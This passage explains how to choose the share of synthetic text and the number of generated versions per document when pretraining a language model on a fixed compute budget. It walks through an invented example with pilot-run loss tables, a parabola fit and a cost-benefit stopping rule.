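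A developer therefore needs to use pilot runs to choose the fraction and the amount. In an invented example, a developer has 5 billion real tokens, a generator the same size as the student, and enough compute to train on 60 billion tokens if generation took no compute. Generating a token takes two thirds as much compute as training on it, so a synthetic fraction $R$ leaves enough compute to train on $60/(1+\tfrac{2}{3}R)$ billion tokens.

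| Synthetic fraction | Generated tokens | Passes over real text | Loss on real held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.6 billion | 8.5 | 1.230 |
| 50% | 22.5 billion | 4.5 | 1.200 |
| 80% | 31.3 billion | 1.6 | 1.206 |

To save compute, the developer could run the pilots with a tenth of the real text and a student model a tenth the size, keeping the number of passes the same. They should also train a student on real text alone, tuning the number of epochs and weight decay separately for that run. If none of the mixtures beats it, there is no reason to generate more synthetic text.

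A parabola through the three losses has its minimum at

$$R = 0.5 + \frac{0.3}{2}\cdot\frac{1.230-1.206}{1.230-2(1.200)+1.206} = 0.6$$

where the loss would be 1.198. If losses vary by 0.003 between seeds, 50% and 60% are equally good, and 50% needs less generated text. The parabola is reasonable between the pilots, but not near 0% or 100%, where the true curve can be much steeper.

Next, the developer keeps 4.5 passes over the real text and varies the number of generated versions of each document. Suppose the losses, averaged over five seeds, are 1.240 with one version, 1.216 with two and 1.202 with four. The first doubling gained 0.024 and the second gained 0.014. The curve described earlier, $L(n)=E+Bn^{-b}$, then gives these gains for each further version:

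| Version | Gain in loss |
|---|---|
| Third | 0.009 |
| Fourth | 0.005 |
| Fifth | 0.003 |
| Sixth | 0.002 |

Generating one more version of every document and training on it uses 14% of the compute budget. This is worthwhile only if it lowers the loss more than the best other use of that compute would. If a pilot shows that a slightly larger student would lower the loss by 0.004 with the same compute, the fourth version is the last one worth generating. With five seeds, each average loss has a standard error of about 0.0013. An error of that size in either of the last two losses would put the gain from the fifth version between 0.0025 and 0.0038, which is still below 0.004, so the decision would not change.

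The developer would stop at four versions, which makes the synthetic fraction 47% and leaves 7% of the budget. If new real documents are for sale, the developer should include them in the same comparison, along with a run that finishes on real text, which needs no extra data. If the final student will be much larger than the pilots, or the budget grows, the developer should test a higher fraction again, because the best fraction rose with compute in both of Roberts and colleagues' settings.
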